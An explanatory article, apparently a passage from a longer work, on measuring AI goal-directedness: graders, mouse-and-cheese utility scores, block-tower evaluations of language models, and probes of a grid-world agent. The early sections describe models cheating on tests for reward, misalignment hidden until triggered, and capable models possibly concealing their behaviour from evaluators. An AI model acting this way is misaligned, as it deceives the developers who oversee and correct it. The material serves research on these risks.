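An experimenter could test for this difference with another pair of documents, one describing a world where developers use every score to adjust the model's weights and the other a world where they delete the scores unread. If the model followed the grader equally in both, it would probably not be protecting its weights. If it followed the grader only in the first, it might be protecting them, or it might have learned that deleted scores are a sign of an unimportant task. Telling these explanations apart would take further comparisons, and the model would have to believe the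 documents. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign that their models doubted the implanted beliefs, but they warn that more capable models might notice that the beliefs were implanted and hide how they would otherwise behave.

### What else changes when a model learns to cheat

A 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for cheating on tests can lead to *emergent misalignment*, meaning harmful or dishonest behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Højmark and colleagues, who cite the study, explain that the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly, and each reward for cheating then pushes it away from what its developers intended.

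This suggests changing what the model takes the developers to intend. In *inoculation prompting*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues also studied, developers explicitly ask for the misbehaviour during training. A model that cheats when asked to is following instructions, so rewarding it no longer reinforces disobedience. The prompt's wording can therefore change what a model learns even when the grader and its scores stay the same. The technique reduces the wider misbehaviour but doesn't reliably remove it. A 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues reports that such measures can hide misalignment until something in the context triggers it.

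Reward-seeking may also make ordinary safety training less effective. If developers penalise a model for lying in certain tests, it may learn to be honest or learn that graders check for lies in tests of that kind, and either lesson raises its score. In earlier work by several of the same researchers, training against deceptive behaviour generalised significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues regard this as preliminary support for the concern.

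## Measuring goal-directedness with the example of a mouse and cheese

A general measure of goal-directedness would make it easier to test whether a language model aims at its grader, or a maze agent at cheese. Every system acts as if it were maximising some utility function, so we can't identify goal-directed systems by checking for this.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes this point in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). One of his examples is a robot that just twitches. If someone records everything the robot did, then assigns a utility of 1 to that exact history and 0 to every other, the robot has maximized that utility function. A stone that lay still would also maximize a function built from its own history. But such a function can't be used to predict the robot's next twitch, because nobody can write it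 down until the twitch has happened.

The scores that researchers fitted to maze agents' choices were more informative because each object had one score, which had to account for many choices. A useful test must therefore limit what the utility function can depend on.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches through the possible continuations, assuming its opponent will reply as well as possible. The other looks up its move for each position in a table. If the table contains the moves that the search would choose, the two programs play identically.

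Now suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching player reads the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the look-up player keeps playing for three in a row and loses to almost anyone. Shah concludes that when we say an agent is pursuing a goal, we are predicting what it will do in new circumstances. A good definition should therefore distinguish the two players, even though we couldn't tell them apart from records of ordinary games.

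The result also depends on whether the searching player is given the new rules. Without them, it too would try to complete rows. Whoever filled in the table presumably wanted the player to win, so a goal helped produce the look-up player even though that player doesn't use one.

A LessWrong reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, suggests calling a system goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as maximising utility. A chess program qualifies, because an onlooker can predict its moves by thinking about how to win. The twitching robot does not, because a short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts it just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and a contrived utility function. Shah objected that for many people without technical expertise, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing a goal.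 Whether the laptop counts as goal-directed would then depend on how much its owner knows about computers.

### Predicting which way a mouse will go

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing predictions based on a goal with random choice, instead of with whatever else an observer knows. Like the reply to Shah, the paper's measure follows Dennett in judging a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. The paper illustrates the measure with a mouse that can go left or right and may find cheese.

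1. Choose the decision to predict and the outcomes that the utility function can depend on. Here the decision is left or right, and the outcome is whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does.
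4. Of these policies, select the one that best predicts the mouse's moves.
5. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's moves, and subtract the same average for a policy that treats all moves as equally likely.

With a single choice, the policies in step 3 have the form

P(left) = exp(βU_left) / (exp(βU_left) + exp(βU_right)),

where U is the utility of each move and β controls how consistently the mouse goes for the higher one. If someone doubles both utilities, the best β halves and the score stays the same, so the arbitrary scale of the utilities doesn't matter.

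Suppose the cheese is on the left and the mouse goes left 90% of the time. The best prediction gives "left" a probability of 0.9, which requires a β of about 1.1. With logarithms to base 2, its average is

0.9 · log₂(0.9) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1) = −0.47.

Random choice gives −1, so the score is −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their scores are 0.69 times the scores in bits.

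| Share of moves to the left | Score in bits | Signed version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 0% | 1 | −1 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always goes to it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues think this makes sense if the score measures how unlikely the mouse's results are to be an accident. They also offer a signed version, which is negative for any mouse that does worse than chance. The signed version is better for testing whether the mouse seeks the cheese, and the unsigned one for testing whether the cheese matters to the mouse at all.

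A mouse that always turns left, without noticing the cheese, also scores 1 bit if the cheese is always on the left. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so this mouse would find it half the time and score 0. Likewise, the two noughts-and-crosses players get different scores only if the test includes games with the new rules. The measure therefore can't replace varied tests like those that exposed the CoinRun agent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the conditions can change the score.

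### Easy goals and contrived ones

If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score, because some function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by allowing the function to depend only on other variables, such as an agent's position in a grid. They note that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions.

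The score also depends on how hard the goal is to achieve. Suppose a mouse chooses between four doors and always picks one with cheese behind it, choosing at random if there are several.

| Doors with cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 |

The mouse always finds cheese, but this is weaker evidence that it wanted cheese when most doors lead to cheese. If two doors have cheese and the mouse always picks the same one, it scores 2 bits of goal-directedness under a utility function that values only that door, and 1 bit under one that values any cheese.

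MacDermott and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the goal-directedness of the best policy each time. The score measured against the true reward fell as the goal became easier to reach. The score stayed high when they used the best-fitting utility function instead, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were rewarded.

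### Objections from missing cheese and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give several variations on the mouse example to argue that the measure fails. In one, there is no cheese, so every route is equally good for finding it and wandering at random looks the same as searching. They argue that the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

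MacDermott and colleagues proved that the score is always 0 when the system can't affect the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the missing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and they warn that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. The objection would be more serious if the score measured how much the mouse wants cheese. A hungry mouse and an indifferent one both score 0 in an empty grid, so an observer has to add cheese to tell them apart.

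In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the observer models the situation. But if the utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, the score is 0, as it is for the mouse with cheese behind all four doors. The score could change if the utility also depended on how soon the mouse got there.

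### How finely to describe the goal

A harder objection is that the mouse's goal can be described in many ways. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, cheese now or cheese later, or just an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that an observer can always add another condition to a goal, and that it is generally very hard to tell which version the mouse is pursuing.

Further tests can rule out some descriptions. Suppose each trial offers either cheddar or brie, equally often, on a randomly chosen side. One mouse always goes to cheddar but ignores brie, and another always goes to whichever cheese is offered.

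| Utility function | Score for the cheddar-only mouse | Score for the mouse that likes both |
|---|---|---|
| Values any cheese | 0.19 bits | 1 bit |
| Values only cheddar | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

The better description gets the higher score for each mouse. If the observer had offered only cheddar, both mice would have scored 1 bit under both descriptions. There will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested, and the observer can only compare descriptions they have thought of. This limits how precisely anyone can state a goal, but some descriptions are still better than others.

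### Two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that decide at the same time, each responding to the other's decision. This creates a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' kind of model doesn't allow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. Game theory has methods for analysing such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

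An observer could still score one mouse by treating the other as part of its surroundings. This would work as long as the other mouse kept behaving the same way, but the score would poorly predict what the first mouse would do with a different companion. The objection matters for AI systems because many of them interact with people and with each other.

### Whether an objective measure exists

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system would not settle the matter either. Two systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways internally, and a mouse might find cheese while representing it only as something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained another network to tell from the weights which task each had learned, but it did no better than guessing.

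That experiment is weak evidence about agents, because the networks sorted data points and did not steer towards anything. It also concerned the networks' weights, not their activations.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that "goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively". In their view, a score describes how well a model fits the agent, not a property of the agent itself. They suggest instead studying how goal-directed behaviour arises in simulations of interacting agents, and looking for features such as persistence.

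The scores depend on an observer's choices, but they aren't arbitrary. Observers who agree on the variables, the utility functions and the test conditions will get the same score from the same behaviour, much as with Flint's definition. A simulation also requires choices, including what counts as persistence. The disagreement is smaller than it appears, since Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear.

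### Willingness and ability

A mouse that goes to the cheese 90% of the time might have a perfect sense of smell and sometimes not bother, or it might always try but have a poor sense of smell. The predictive measure gives both mice 0.53 bits. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two cases with the formula

G = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the agent's abilities − random performance).

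If the first mouse could find the cheese every time, it scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the second could find it at most 90% of the time, it scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1. A score of 1 means an agent uses its abilities fully, even if it often fails. A negative score means the agent does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

Everitt and colleagues estimated a language model's abilities by giving it the parts of a task separately. The tasks involved three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high.

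| Task | What the model had to do | What the researchers tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Build the two towers despite random errors and irrelevant text | The same, and building a given arrangement |
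| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

Each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height, so a model could improve its estimate by measuring again. For the first task, the researchers recorded the model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If the simulated builder's towers average 17 cm, random towers 15 cm and the model's own towers 16 cm, the model scores 0.5.

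In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Its towers were less equal than they could have been.

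Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, although they seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the two tasks that required measuring. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to plan one, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at a particular task.

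Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still performed well below what its measuring ability allowed.

"Willingness" is partly a figure of speech here. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would also reduce the number of measurements. The method also assumes that a model makes a full effort on the separate parts and understands how they fit together. On three of the tasks, the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing current systems.

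### A language model in a grid world

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map of a grid, and it reasoned before choosing each move towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and had varying numbers of walls.

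The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as heading towards one corner.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. However, only 2.8% of all moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance. Clearer evidence comes from another test, in which two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of those runs.

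Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS-20B, rather like the agent in Keys and Chests, may have learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not always override this association.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its activations from just before it began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. For 11×11 grids, the best probe classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear one. Together, the predictions formed a blurred map of the grid. Even in the largest grids, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones, but the walls were much less clear on the map.

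Arghal and colleagues calculated the best moves on this decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. In many of these cases, then, the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Its moves alone could not have shown this, because a model that has the goal's location wrong can make the same wrong move as one that is not pursuing the goal.

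A map with errors unrelated to the model's beliefs would also make some wrong moves count as right, so the figure should be read with some caution. Overall, 82.5% of the model's moves were right on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the real grid, so the real grid was the better guide to its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

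They also tried to read the model's planned moves from its activations. A probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those after, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before reasoning worked better, though the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time. The map was harder to decode after reasoning. This suggests that reasoning shifts the activations from encoding the layout of the grid towards encoding the next move.

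Finally, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's moves did not change when they replaced activations in a single layer at the positions in the text where the probes had worked. Replacing activations had an effect only when they did it in every layer at once, at either the text of the grid or immediately before the answer. In the cheese-maze network, by contrast, editing a single activation often redirected the agent. The probes therefore show that GPT-OSS-20B's activations contain a rough map, but not that the model uses the map at those positions to choose its moves.
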